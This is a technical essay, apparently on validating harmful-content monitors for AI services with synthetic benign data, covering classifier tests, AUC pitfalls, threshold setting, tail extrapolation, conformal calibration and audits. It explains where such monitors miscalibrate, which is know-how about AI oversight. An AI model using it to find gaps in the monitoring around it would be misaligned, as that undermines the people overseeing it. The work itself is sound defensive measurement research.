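*How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks* (Das, Favaro and colleagues, 2023) recommends examining the whole distribution of weights. A good generator produces a narrow peak around 1. A tail of large weights indicates real data that the generator underproduces, and a tail of small weights indicates examples that it overproduces. Developers should look for large weights among the real examples, because messages that the generator never writes cannot appear in its output. They should look for small weights among the generated examples. *CaloDREAM* (2024), which presents a generator of particle-detector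 signals, evaluates the weights on both sets for this reason. A peak near 1 does not by itself show that a generator is good. In *Jet Diffusion versus JetGPT* (2023), three generators of collision events all had weights mostly near 1, but each also had a cluster of extremely small weights, which indicates a clear failure.

Das and colleagues were partly responding to Kansal and colleagues, who had distorted simulated jets (sprays of particles from a collision) to find out which tests would detect the changes. When Kansal and colleagues altered the individual particles, their classifiers reached an AUC of 0.64 to 0.99. The AUC was 0.52 to 0.55 when they altered only the distribution of jet masses, and 0.50 when they removed the heaviest jets.

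The low AUC for the missing jets follows from how AUC is calculated. If a generator omits a share ε of the real data and reproduces the rest perfectly, even the best possible classifier has an AUC of 0.5 + ε/2. If the generator omits 0.9% of real traffic, the AUC still rounds to 0.50, yet a monitor with an FPR of 0.1% on the generated traffic could have an FPR of about 1% on real traffic.

Das and colleagues distorted the masses in the same data set in similar ways, using 100,000 distorted and 100,000 undistorted jets for training. When they removed the heaviest jets, the AUC was again close to 0.5, but the weights had a long upper tail that contained only undistorted jets. Selecting the jets in that tail identified the missing heavy ones. Das and colleagues consider distortions of this kind highly unrealistic for a physics generator, but a generator of user messages seems quite likely to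 omit a small category of traffic.

Examining the weights does not answer all of Kansal and colleagues' objections to classifier tests. They argue that neural networks are hard to interpret, that the result depends on the architecture and the random starting point, and that training is slow. Each generator also needs its own classifier, so it is hard to compare two generators fairly. Das and colleagues had to combine 25 saved networks from five training runs to get stable results, which supports the complaint about randomness. Even so, Diefenbacher and colleagues describe the classifier test as the gold standard for validating generators in high-energy physics, because it provides a single number and a way to locate the errors.

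The weights can also help explain the gap. Das and colleagues examined a generator of photon showers, the cascades of particles that photons produce in a detector. They found that it made too few showers that left no energy in the detector's third layer and too many that left a little energy in exactly one cell there. They suspect that both errors arose because the noise they added during training pushed faint signals above or below the minimum energy that counts as a signal. In another generator, they used the weights to find a badly modelled jet mass that physicists do not usually check. A monitor's developer could likewise group the highest-weight messages by length, language, topic or formatting, and then change the generator's prompt.

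All this requires a classifier that is more accurate than the generator. For collision events with few particles, Das and colleagues put the generator's error in the density at about 1% for the better type of network, and expect a classifier to estimate the ratio to within about 0.1%. A developer cannot assume the same margin for conversations. Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend checking the classifier by weighting each generated example by w(x) and comparing the result with real data. For example, if half of real messages are in lower case, about half of the generated messages should be too, after weighting. A mismatch shows that the classifier is unreliable, but a match on a few features does not prove that it is reliable. The same reweighting can also help correct a monitor's threshold.

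### Tests that do not use a classifier

Kansal and colleagues prefer a Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples' features. It detected every distortion in their jet data, including the missing heavy jets. But it cannot detect differences that leave the means and covariances unchanged. In one of their experiments with artificial data, it did not distinguish a single-peaked distribution from a mixture of two distributions with the same means and covariances.

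Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, compared five tests that do not train a classifier. They distorted a known distribution by an amount ε and found the smallest ε that each test could detect. The known distribution was either a mixture of several Gaussians, which has many peaks, or a single Gaussian with correlated features. Where they could calculate the exact likelihood ratio, they used it as a benchmark, since no test is more powerful at distinguishing two known distributions.

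The table gives their results for 20 features and 50,000 examples in each sample, at 95% confidence. Smaller numbers mean a more sensitive test. In the last column, they shuffled a fraction ε of each feature's values, which weakens the correlations between features but leaves each feature's own distribution unchanged.

| Test | Shifted means, mixture | Shifted means, single Gaussian | Weakened correlations, single Gaussian |
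|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov (one feature at a time) | 0.005 | 0.048 | not detected |
| Sliced Kolmogorov–Smirnov (random projections) | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| Sliced Wasserstein (random projections) | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.044 | 0.060 | 0.031 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Exact likelihood ratio | 0.0002 | 0.006 | not available |

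No test is the most sensitive to every kind of difference. Comparing one feature at a time was about ten times as sensitive as most of the other tests to shifted means in the mixture, but it could not detect lost correlations, even when Grossi and colleagues had removed them completely. Applied to a monitor's synthetic benign data, it would miss a generator that writes the right shares of short messages and chemistry questions but never writes a short chemistry question. The Fréchet distance was the most sensitive to weakened correlations.

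In the benchmark, the exact likelihood ratio could detect shifts in the means about a tenth the size of the smallest that the best practical test could detect, or less. A classifier is trained to approximate this ratio, which is a reason to expect good results, but Grossi and colleagues did not include one in the comparison. They see the simpler tests as points of comparison for classifier tests, which can strongly reject a generator for minor faults. Some of the simpler tests are also fast. On the single Gaussian, computing the null distribution took about two minutes for the test that checks one feature at a time and nearly four hours for the maximum mean discrepancy. A developer could run the fast tests on simple features such as message length and use a classifier to look for unusual combinations of features.

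### Differences that do not affect the monitor

A classifier may also separate real and generated examples easily because of differences that have no effect on the monitor. For example, when Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested image generators using raw pixels, their tests told real from generated pictures almost perfectly, however good the pictures looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. When they repeated the tests on features from a network trained to recognise objects in natural photographs, the results differed between generators, and they thought the rankings were useful for choosing among them.

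Text has similar artefacts. In the earlier example, where a final full stop separates all generated messages from all real ones, the total variation distance is 1, so the bound on the FPR is useless. Yet a monitor that ignores final punctuation might have the same FPR on both sets.

Differences in subject matter can also dominate the result. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used their test to compare machine learning papers from different fields. With only 138 to 394 held-out papers, it detected the difference in all 500 trials for each pair of fields. Stems of words such as "inequality" and "tight" were characteristic of papers on learning theory, and those of "infer" and "Markov" were characteristic of papers on Bayesian inference. A test on user messages may likewise show only that the generator wrote too many chemistry questions, which the developer could have found by counting topics.

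One remedy is to compare messages within each topic. Diefenbacher and colleagues give a version of the density ratio for data that depend on a condition c, such as the topic:

w(x|c) = P0(x|c)/Q0(x|c) = P0(x, c)/Q0(x, c)

The second equality holds only if c has the same distribution in both samples. A developer could generate chemistry questions, coding requests and so on in the same proportions as in real traffic, and give the classifier both the topic and the message. Large weights would then reflect differences in how people write about a topic. Matching the topics requires reliable topic labels for the real traffic, and the overall mix still has to be right when the developer calculates the FPR.

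It is also worth running a two-sample test on the monitor's own score, s(x), because the score alone determines whether the monitor flags an example. Here each example is a single number, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works well. Its statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores, which is also the largest difference between the two FPRs at any threshold:

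max over t of |P0(s(x) > t) − Q0(s(x) > t)|

This gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the real and generated messages themselves, and it is often much smaller. It could be zero in the full-stop example. For the earlier monitor that had learned to treat lower-case typing as harmful, it would be 49 percentage points, because the FPR was 50% on real messages and 1% on generated ones.

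The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is too coarse to check a very low FPR. With 31,000 real and 31,000 generated examples, the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions must exceed about 1.1 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, which is eleven times an FPR of 0.1%. The two sets of scores can therefore pass even if the monitor's real FPR is several times too high, so a developer needs to examine the highest scores separately. A pass also applies only to the monitor tested, because a retrained version may respond to an artefact that did not affect the old one.

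A developer can also compare generated and real data using the features the monitor receives, which lie between the full message and the final score. For an activation probe, these are the activations, and a classifier trained to separate generated from real examples by their activations can find differences that a future probe might learn to use. Lopez-Paz and Oquab similarly switched from pixels to features. However, a feature extractor may discard a difference that a monitor with access to the full text would use, so the extractor should match the monitor as closely as possible.

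### How many real examples a generated sample is worth

Examples are easy to generate, so a developer can test a monitor on ten million of them. The measured false positive rate (FPR) will have almost no statistical error, but it will still be the FPR on the generator's distribution rather than on real data. Diefenbacher and colleagues separate the total error into a statistical part, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a model part, which remains however many examples the generator produces. They define a generator's equivalent size as the number of real examples whose statistical error would equal the generator's model error.

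The same definition works for an FPR. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of generated examples but 0.5% of real ones, an error of 0.4 percentage points. An estimate from about 310 independent real exchanges would have a standard error of the same size, so for measuring this FPR, even an unlimited supply of generated examples is worth only about 310 real ones. If the generated and real rates were 0.12% and 0.10%, the supply would be worth about 25,000 real examples.

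Equivalent size depends on the quantity being estimated. Data from the same generator might estimate average message length as well as a million real messages would, but estimate the FPR only as well as a few hundred would. A developer also needs real data to calculate the equivalent size for the FPR, because the calculation requires the true FPR.

Physicists care about equivalent size because they often train a generator on a small sample from a computationally intensive simulation, then use it to produce many more events. If a generator trained on 10,000 simulated events has an equivalent size of 50,000, it amplifies its training data by a factor of five. The extra information comes from the network's assumption that the true distribution is smooth. Diefenbacher and colleagues compare this to estimating the minimum of a parabola from ten data points. Fitting a parabola gives a much better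 estimate than taking the lowest point, because the fit uses knowledge of the curve's shape. A neural network's smoothness assumption is weaker, but it can still help when it is correct.

Amplification is difficult to measure. The earliest methods compared the generator with the true distribution or with a very large set of real data, which a developer who needs a generator is unlikely to have. Newer methods use either the disagreement between several trained networks or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a classifier's scores. Diefenbacher and colleagues warn that the disagreement method depends on accurate estimates of the networks' uncertainty, and that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method cannot measure large amplification factors precisely.

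Amplification also reduces resolution. According to theoretical work they review, a larger equivalent size means that fewer divisions of the data can be trusted, unless the network has helpful assumptions built in. This makes amplification a poor fit for a monitor with an FPR of 0.1%, which depends entirely on the highest-scoring thousandth of benign traffic.

Diefenbacher and colleagues conclude that amplification can work for well-understood simulations, but that physicists cannot simply amplify experimental measurements, which probably contain unknown features. User traffic is more like the measurements. The researchers also note that accuracy is difficult to define for a language model, because there is no first-principles theory of text. A language model prompted to write user messages may never have been trained on the service's traffic. In that case, there is no training sample to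 amplify, although the model's output still has an equivalent size.

A developer could fine-tune the language model on 10,000 real conversations, but that sample would miss many rare kinds of message. A kind that makes up 1 in 50,000 messages has an 82% chance of not appearing in it. The model may have learned about that kind in its general training, but the sample gives it no information about how often this service's users write it. Fifty such kinds together make up 0.1% of traffic, enough to double an FPR of 0.1% if the monitor flags them all.

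## Testing discrimination near the decision threshold

Whether an operator can tolerate a doubled false positive rate depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed harmful exchange. The same comparison determines where the threshold should be. Once the threshold is set, only the monitor's accuracy near it matters, and that is hard to measure because very few benign examples score that high.

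### The threshold that minimises cost

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FA and a miss costs C_M, in any common unit, such as minutes of staff time. If π is the base rate of harm, the average cost per exchange is

cost = (1 − π) × FPR × C_FA + π × (1 − TPR) × C_M

Flagging a particular exchange x contributes (1 − π) × P0(x) × C_FA to this average, and letting it through contributes π × P1(x) × C_M. The operator should flag x when letting it through would cost more, which means when

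P1(x)/P0(x) > (C_FA × (1 − π)) / (C_M × π)

If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag an exchange when it is more than about ten times (99,999/10,000) as probable among harmful exchanges as among benign ones.

The cut of 10 is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly raises both the TPR and the FPR. The slope is the ratio of the TPR increase to the FPR increase, and it equals the density ratio of the scores at the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the combined loss from misses and false alarms only while the slope is above 10.

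The table shows the effect of different thresholds for a monitor whose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each class, with mean 0 for generated benign examples and mean 3 for harmful ones. At a score s, the ratio of harmful to benign density is exp(3s − 4.5). For now, the table assumes that real benign scores have the same distribution as generated ones, and that one exchange in 100,000 is harmful.

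| Aim | Cut on P1/P0 | Score threshold | TPR | False alarms per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors in total | 99,999 | 5.34 | 1% | fewer than 1 |
| FPR of 0.1% | 118 | 3.09 | 46% | 1,000 |
| Lowest cost, if a miss costs 10,000 false alarms | 10 | 2.27 | 77% | 11,700 |
| Highest TPR − FPR | 1 | 1.50 | 93% | 66,800 |

The difference TPR − FPR is the Youden index, which medical researchers often maximise when they choose a cut-off for a diagnostic test. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* points out that the index weights sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR) equally, and ignores how common the disease is and how serious each kind of error is. On this traffic, maximising the index makes sense only if a miss is about as bad as 100,000 false alarms.

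Few operators know their base rate to within a factor of ten. If harm occurred once in a million exchanges instead of once in 100,000, the cut would be 100 instead of 10. The harm done by a miss is even harder to estimate. Kramár and colleagues explicitly weighted the two kinds of error for their Gemini probes, but most developers set a maximum FPR and catch as much harm as they can within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, recommend it where people cannot agree on how to weight the errors or find it morally unacceptable to do so. A maximum FPR still implies a relative weight, though. In the example, a limit of 0.1% amounts to treating a miss as 850 times as bad as a false alarm.

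A monitor trained on generated benign examples learns log(P1/Q0) rather than log(P1/P0), so an operator still has to search for a threshold instead of calculating it from the desired ratio. If the score were log(P1/P0), the threshold for a cut of 10 would be ln 10 = 2.3, but in the earlier two-feature example that threshold would flag about half of real benign traffic.

### Why the AUC barely changes

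Now suppose real benign scores differ a little from generated ones, with a mean of 0.3 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. The harmful scores stay the same. The two benign distributions overlap almost completely.

| Measure | Generated benign | Real benign |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.965 |
| Average TPR for FPRs up to 10% | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Average TPR for FPRs up to 0.1% | 0.36 | 0.17 |
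| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 46% | 24% |
| FPR at a threshold of 3.09 | 0.10% | 0.56% |

At the chosen threshold, the monitor raises 5.6 times as many false alarms as expected, but a developer who compared only the AUCs would probably conclude that the generated data were good enough. Raising the threshold to 3.70 brings the FPR back to 0.1%, but the monitor then catches 24% of harmful exchanges instead of 46%.

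The AUC changes so little because it gives every benign example the same weight, and most benign examples, real or generated, score far below any harmful one. The same small mismatch does more damage at a stricter FPR target, where the threshold is further into the tail. Scores above 0 are only 1.2 times as common among real examples as among generated ones (61% compared with 50%), but scores above the threshold that flags 0.01% of generated examples are about 9 times as common.

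A high AUC can also make a monitor look better than it is even when the data are right. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* (Parodi, Verda and colleagues, 2022) shows that, when the two groups are equal in size, the AUC overstates the share of cases that a test classifies correctly at its best threshold, by an amount that depends on the shape of the curve. For the generated data above, the AUC is 0.983, but the best threshold classifies 93.3% of a balanced test set correctly.

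The third and fourth measures in the table avoid most of these problems. The TPR at a fixed FPR measures the monitor's performance at the threshold the operator will use. The average TPR over a range of low FPRs is the area under that part of the ROC curve (the partial AUC) divided by the width of the range. Because this average combines many thresholds, it is less sensitive to the exact scores of a few examples, which helps when a developer compares several monitors on a small test set.

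Restricting a comparison to part of the ROC curve can change its conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a study in which Jiang and colleagues compared how well a computer and radiologists told malignant from benign tumours on mammograms. The difference was not significant over the whole ROC curve (p = 0.21), but the computer was significantly better in the region where the TPR was at least 90% (p = 0.03). That region mattered most because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

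The FPR range of a partial AUC has to match how the classifier will be used. *Quantitative maps of genetic interactions in yeast* uses a partial AUC for FPRs from 0 to 10%, together with the TPR at an FPR of 1%, because biologists can follow up only the first few candidates on a list. For a monitor with an FPR limit of 0.1%, a range of 10% is a hundred times too wide. In the table, the partial AUC over that range falls by only about an eighth on real data, while the TPR at the monitor's own limit falls by almost half.

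### How precisely a test can measure a low FPR

Looking only at the tail leaves very little data. If the true false positive rate is 0.1%, a test set of 1,000 benign examples will produce about one false alarm on average, and it could easily produce none or three.

When the examples are independent, the number of false alarms follows a binomial distribution. An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains every FPR that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. The table gives 95% intervals for test sets in which the monitor flags exactly 0.1% of the benign examples.

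| Benign examples | False alarms | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% |

If the monitor raises no false alarms in n benign examples, the developer can be 95% confident that its FPR is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because a monitor with a true FPR of f has a (1 − f)^n chance of raising no false alarms. That chance is roughly e^(−nf), which falls to 5% when nf is about 3. No false alarms in 3,000 examples therefore puts the FPR below about 0.1%, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 examples without a false alarm.

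Published results are often less precise than they look. Sharma and colleagues measured an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on real conversations. If no conversation went from refused to not refused, a binomial interval for that increase runs from 0.23 to 0.59 points. The interval would be wider if several of the extra refusals came from the same user.

The TPR at a fixed FPR is uncertain for two reasons. The first is the limited number of harmful examples. If a monitor catches 46 out of 100, the 95% interval for its TPR is 36% to 56%. The second is that this interval treats the threshold as fixed, when the developer has to estimate it from the benign examples. Suppose the developer of the Gaussian monitor has 1,000 benign examples and picks the threshold that flags exactly one. The true FPR at that threshold will usually be between 0.02% and 0.56%, and the TPR between 31% and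 68%.

All these intervals describe the distribution that supplied the examples, so adding synthetic examples only narrows the interval around the FPR on synthetic examples. If the developer tests the Gaussian monitor on a million generated examples, the interval will be close to 0.094% to 0.106%, but the FPR on real traffic will still be 0.56%.

### Choosing and testing a threshold on the same data

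If a developer picks the threshold that flags 0.1% of a set of benign examples and then measures the FPR on the same examples, the measured FPR will be 0.1% however bad the monitor is. The measured TPR can also be misleading. It can be too high if the developer searches for the threshold with the best balance of errors, because that threshold partly fits chance patterns in the sample.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this bias on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that screens for depression. The researchers drew many samples from a large set of participants and found the best cut-off in each. In the full set, the best cut-off was a score of 8 or higher. In samples of 100 people, the apparent best ranged from 2 to 21, and the measured sensitivity was on average 6.4 percentage points too high. In samples of 1,000, it ranged from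 5 to 11, and sensitivity was on average 1.8 points too high. When the researchers fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance, the bias disappeared.

The bias is worse for a weak test. *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point* (2020) reports simulations of a test whose true Youden index was 0.2. The empirical estimate was 40% too high on average with 50 people in each group and 18% too high with 200. An estimator that assumed a particular form for the density ratio between the groups was 4% too high with 50 people and 0.7% too high with 200. Much of the empirical estimate's bias therefore came from fitting noise in the ROC curve.

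A developer can correct for the bias from choosing and testing a cut-off on the same data by using a separate test set or, when data are scarce, the bootstrap. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020), in *cutpointr*, describe software that draws repeated samples from the data with replacement, chooses a cut-off in each, and tests it on the examples left out of that sample. They applied it to a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts that 532 people had answered, 36 of whom had previously attempted suicide. The sum of sensitivity and specificity had a median of 1.76 on the data used to choose the cut-off and 1.72 on the data left out. The cut-off was fairly stable, since 777 of 1,000 samples gave the same one.

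The estimate of the best threshold also converges slowly as the number of examples, n, grows. Expected loss is nearly flat around the best threshold, so a threshold that is off by d increases the loss by only about d². Only the examples that score between the two thresholds help the developer tell them apart, and their number is proportional to n × d. The random error in the measured difference in loss is therefore about √(d/n). The developer can distinguish the thresholds only when d² exceeds √(d/n), which happens when d is larger than about n^(−1/3).

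Halving the error in the threshold therefore takes 8 times as many examples, rather than the usual 4. Merkl and Mohammadi (2007) proved in *Optimal third root asymptotic bounds in the statistical estimation of thresholds* that no method can beat this rate in general for smooth score distributions that cross at a single point. But the extra error from using the wrong threshold shrinks faster, as n^(−2/3), so 8 times as many examples reduce it to a quarter.

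The slow rate also complicates confidence intervals. *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* (2017) notes that the standard bootstrap is inconsistent for estimators of this kind, so it can give the wrong spread even with unlimited data. The spread of bootstrapped cut-offs is therefore only a rough guide to the uncertainty in the best cut-off.

A threshold set at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) does not have this problem. It is a percentile of the benign scores, and its sampling error halves when the number of benign examples quadruples. Setting it also requires no harmful examples, which are usually scarcer than benign ones.

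### The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm

A threshold that flags 0.1% of a benign sample has a true FPR above 0.1% about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* by simulating 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each, about half of them benign. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the benign examples. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

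Their remedy works with any classifier that outputs a score. The developer chooses a limit α for the FPR and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Randomly split the benign examples into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on the first half, together with the harmful examples.
3. Score the n benign examples in the second half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
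4. For each rank k, calculate the probability that a threshold at the k-th score has a true FPR above α: v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n.
5. Use the score with the smallest rank k for which v(k) is at most δ.

Let t* be the score that exactly a share α of all benign examples exceed. The k-th lowest of the n scores is too low a threshold if it lies below t*, which happens when at least k of the scores do. Each score lies below t* with probability 1 − α, so the binomial formula gives the probability that the threshold is too low, whatever the distribution of the scores. Conformal methods also set thresholds from ranked scores, but their basic guarantee concerns the average error over many samples.

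The strictest threshold available is the highest of the n scores, and it is still too low with probability (1 − α)^n. If that exceeds δ, no rank will do. The developer therefore needs at least

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

benign examples to set the threshold. For a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, the minimum is 59. For a limit of 0.1%, it is 2,995, or 5,990 in total if the developer also trains the classifier on half of the benign data. A developer with a finished monitor can skip the first two steps and use all the benign examples that played no part in training.

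A developer who uses only the minimum gets the guarantee but misses more harm. The table shows the algorithm's results for the Gaussian monitor, with a limit of 0.1% and thresholds set on generated examples. The TPR and the real FPR are medians over repeated samples.

| Generated benign examples | Examples above the threshold | TPR | FPR on real traffic | Chance that the real FPR exceeds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
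| 2,995 | 0 | 31% | 0.18% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 38% | 0.31% | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 44% | 0.49% | almost 100% |

If the examples came from real traffic, every figure in the last column would be at most 5%. With generated examples, the guarantee covers only the false positive rate on generated data. Collecting more generated examples makes the rate on real traffic worse, because the threshold falls towards 3.09 as the sample grows, and the developer loses the partial protection of the higher threshold set with a small sample.

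Real examples may not satisfy the conditions either. Tong, Feng and Li acknowledge the limitation that the examples in each class must be independent draws from a single distribution. Live traffic can violate this requirement because it includes many conversations from the same users and changes over time.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

A developer with only a few hundred real benign examples cannot use the umbrella algorithm at an FPR limit of 0.1%, but may be willing to assume a shape for the score distribution. If benign scores are normally distributed, the threshold for that FPR is the mean plus 3.09 standard deviations, and every example helps to estimate the mean and standard deviation. Estimating the threshold equally well by counting examples in the tail would take about 15 times as many examples.

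Tong, Xia and colleagues use this approach to remove the minimum sample size requirement. They assume that the features of both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariances, and calculate the threshold from the fitted distributions. They were motivated by a lung cancer data set with only 31 mesothelioma patients, the group whose misclassification they wanted to limit. To limit that error rate to 5% with 95% confidence, the umbrella algorithm would have required 59 such patients just to set the threshold.

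A weaker assumption is enough to estimate the ROC curve. Hsieh and Turnbull analyse the binormal model, in which both classes have normal scores after some unknown transformation that preserves their order. The curve then depends on just two numbers, a and b:

TPR = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(FPR))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the Gaussian example, a = 3 and b = 1 for generated benign data, and a = 2.7 and b = 1.1 for real data. A developer can estimate a and b from moderate scores and read off the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The model doesn't say which score gives that FPR, however, so the developer still has to find the threshold some other way.

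The middle of the score distribution is a poor guide to its tail. Suppose that 99% of benign exchanges have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the remaining 1%, perhaps questions about computer security, have mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation. The overall mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 1.03, and a histogram of a few hundred scores would look normal. For a target false positive rate of 0.1%, a normal fit puts the threshold at 3.21. The true rate at that threshold is 0.3%, and nearly four fifths of the false positives come from the 1% of exchanges with the higher mean.

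Thiele and Hirschfeld used simulations to measure the benefit and risk of assuming normal scores when estimating the best Youden cut-off. When the scores were normal, a normal fit to 30 observations was about as accurate as a direct search over 1,000. When the scores followed lognormal or gamma distributions, which are skewed, the normal fit gave the wrong cut-off. Bootstrapping and smoothing the empirical curve worked better in those cases because neither assumes a particular distribution.

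Developers can use extreme value theory to model only the tail. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) explains that, under mild conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one family of distributions, whatever distribution the draws came from. The tail is exponential, heavy or bounded. If it is exponential, the logarithm of the share of examples above a score s is almost a straight line in s for high scores, so a developer can fit the line to the highest observed scores and extend it.

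Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested such a fit on a closely related problem. They used m queries to estimate the share of queries that would make a language model produce harmful instructions with more than a given probability, when that share was below 1 in m. This share has the same form as an FPR, with the probability in place of a monitor's score. They transformed the probabilities and fitted a line to the ten highest values. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed values.

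The line was typically wrong by a factor of about 7 with 100 queries and 6 with 1,000. The normal fit was wrong by a factor of about 2,000 with 100 queries and 11,000 with 1,000, so more data did not help. Averaging the forecasts over many samples halved the error of the line but barely improved the normal fit, which suggests that the normal fit had the wrong shape rather than just being noisy. In a separate test, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety, and the line gave them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

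An error by a factor of 6 is small for a forecast of very rare events, but it could turn an expected FPR of 0.1% into 0.6%. Jones and colleagues also warn that a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the sample, and that the sample may not reach far enough into the tail. This could happen when validating a monitor if the sample lacks a rare kind of message, such as the pasted error logs in the earlier example, because a curve fitted to the other scores cannot show that the monitor flags every log.

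Extrapolating to rarer events is also different from extrapolating to another population. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same model-written set and did not study a shift between them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise uses extreme value theory to forecast risk on unseen queries from the distribution already sampled. For the Gaussian monitor with a threshold of 3.09, even a perfect fit to the generated scores would give an estimated FPR of 0.1%, while the rate on real traffic is 0.56%.

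## Correcting the threshold with a small sample of real traffic

A small sample of real benign exchanges can correct a threshold set on synthetic ones. The developer leaves the classifier unchanged, scores the real exchanges, and moves the threshold to the score that only 0.1% of them exceed.

### What a reset repairs

Resetting the threshold would bring the Gaussian monitor's false positive rate on real traffic down from 0.56% to the intended 0.1%. It wouldn't change how a monitor ranks messages, so the two-feature monitor that had learned to treat lower-case typing as harmful would still miss most harmful messages.

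The real examples must not have been used in training. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) shows that a classifier trained to keep one class's errors within a limit exceeds that limit on average, because it overfits the training sample.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the reset a precise guarantee. With n real benign examples and scores that rise with suspicion, the conformal p-value of a new exchange x is

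p(x) = (1 + number of the n examples that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

The monitor flags x when p(x) is at most α, the limit on the FPR. If x is benign and comes from the same distribution as the n examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance of a flag is at most α. This bound holds however bad the score is. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with a limit of 0.1% the monitor can't flag anything unless n is at least 999.

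This guarantee is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With a single sample of 999, the true FPR has a 37% chance of being above 0.1% and a 14% chance of being above 0.2%. The relative spread of the true FPR is roughly 1/√(nα), or 32% with 10,000 examples and 10% with 100,000. Bates and colleagues simulated many practitioners, each with a separate sample, and found that inferences based on the average guarantee could be systematically invalid for a large fraction of them.

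They therefore adjust the p-values so that, with probability 1 − δ, the bound on the FPR holds at every threshold at once. A developer can then look at the scores before choosing a threshold, which the umbrella algorithm does not allow. The smallest adjusted p-value is about 2 ln(1/δ)/n. At 90% confidence, guaranteeing an FPR of at most 0.1% requires about 4,600 real examples, twice as many as the umbrella algorithm needs for one limit fixed in advance.

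### Traffic without labels

All of this assumes that the developer knows which real exchanges are benign. Live traffic comes without labels, but the developer can rearrange the earlier formula for the flag rate to find the FPR:

FPR = (flag rate − π × TPR) / (1 − π)

With a flag rate of 0.05%, a harmful share π of 0.01% and a TPR of 80%, correct flags make up 0.008% of traffic and the FPR is about 0.042%. If π were 0.05%, the same flag rate would imply an FPR of only 0.01%. The developer rarely knows π that well, and often has to estimate the TPR from generated attacks alone. But as long as the TPR is at least as high as the FPR, the flag rate is an upper bound on the FPR, which the developer can measure without labels.

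Unlabelled harmful examples in the traffic sample usually make the threshold too strict, as in the earlier chemistry example. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) proves this for particle physics, where traces of an unknown signal can leak into the background sample. If the leaked examples tend to score higher than background, the error rate stays below its limit and the search loses some sensitivity. The proof does not apply if they score low, or if they also leak into the training data.

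Low-scoring harmful examples in the sample raise the FPR only slightly. If a share ε of the sample is harmful, the FPR is at most α/(1 − ε), which is 0.101% for α = 0.1% and ε = 1%. Harmful examples in the benign training set are a bigger problem, because the monitor may learn to score such requests as normal.

### Shadow deployment and audits

In a shadow deployment, the operator runs the monitor on live traffic and records its scores without acting on them, as Anthropic has done with a classifier for Claude. One day of scores gives the flag rate at every threshold for the actual mix of users and topics. A few weeks of scores show how much the rate varies between weekdays and weekends.

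The monitor doesn't protect anyone while it runs without blocking. Its flag rate may also change once it starts blocking, because users whose harmless questions are blocked often rephrase them and try again, and each attempt can raise another false alarm.

To separate false alarms from correct flags, people have to read some of the exchanges. Reading a random sample would waste almost all of their time, so an audit samples high-scoring exchanges more heavily and weights the labels to correct for this. If reviewers read one in fifteen of the exchanges in a score range, each one they read counts as fifteen. The table shows a hypothetical audit of one day's traffic, with a million exchanges and 500 flags.

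| Score | Exchanges | Labelled | Weight of each label | Harmful ones found | Estimated harmful total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 500 | 200 | 2.5 | 32 | 80 |
| Just below it | 4,500 | 300 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Lower | 995,000 | 500 | 1,990 | 0 | 0, but possibly 6,000 |

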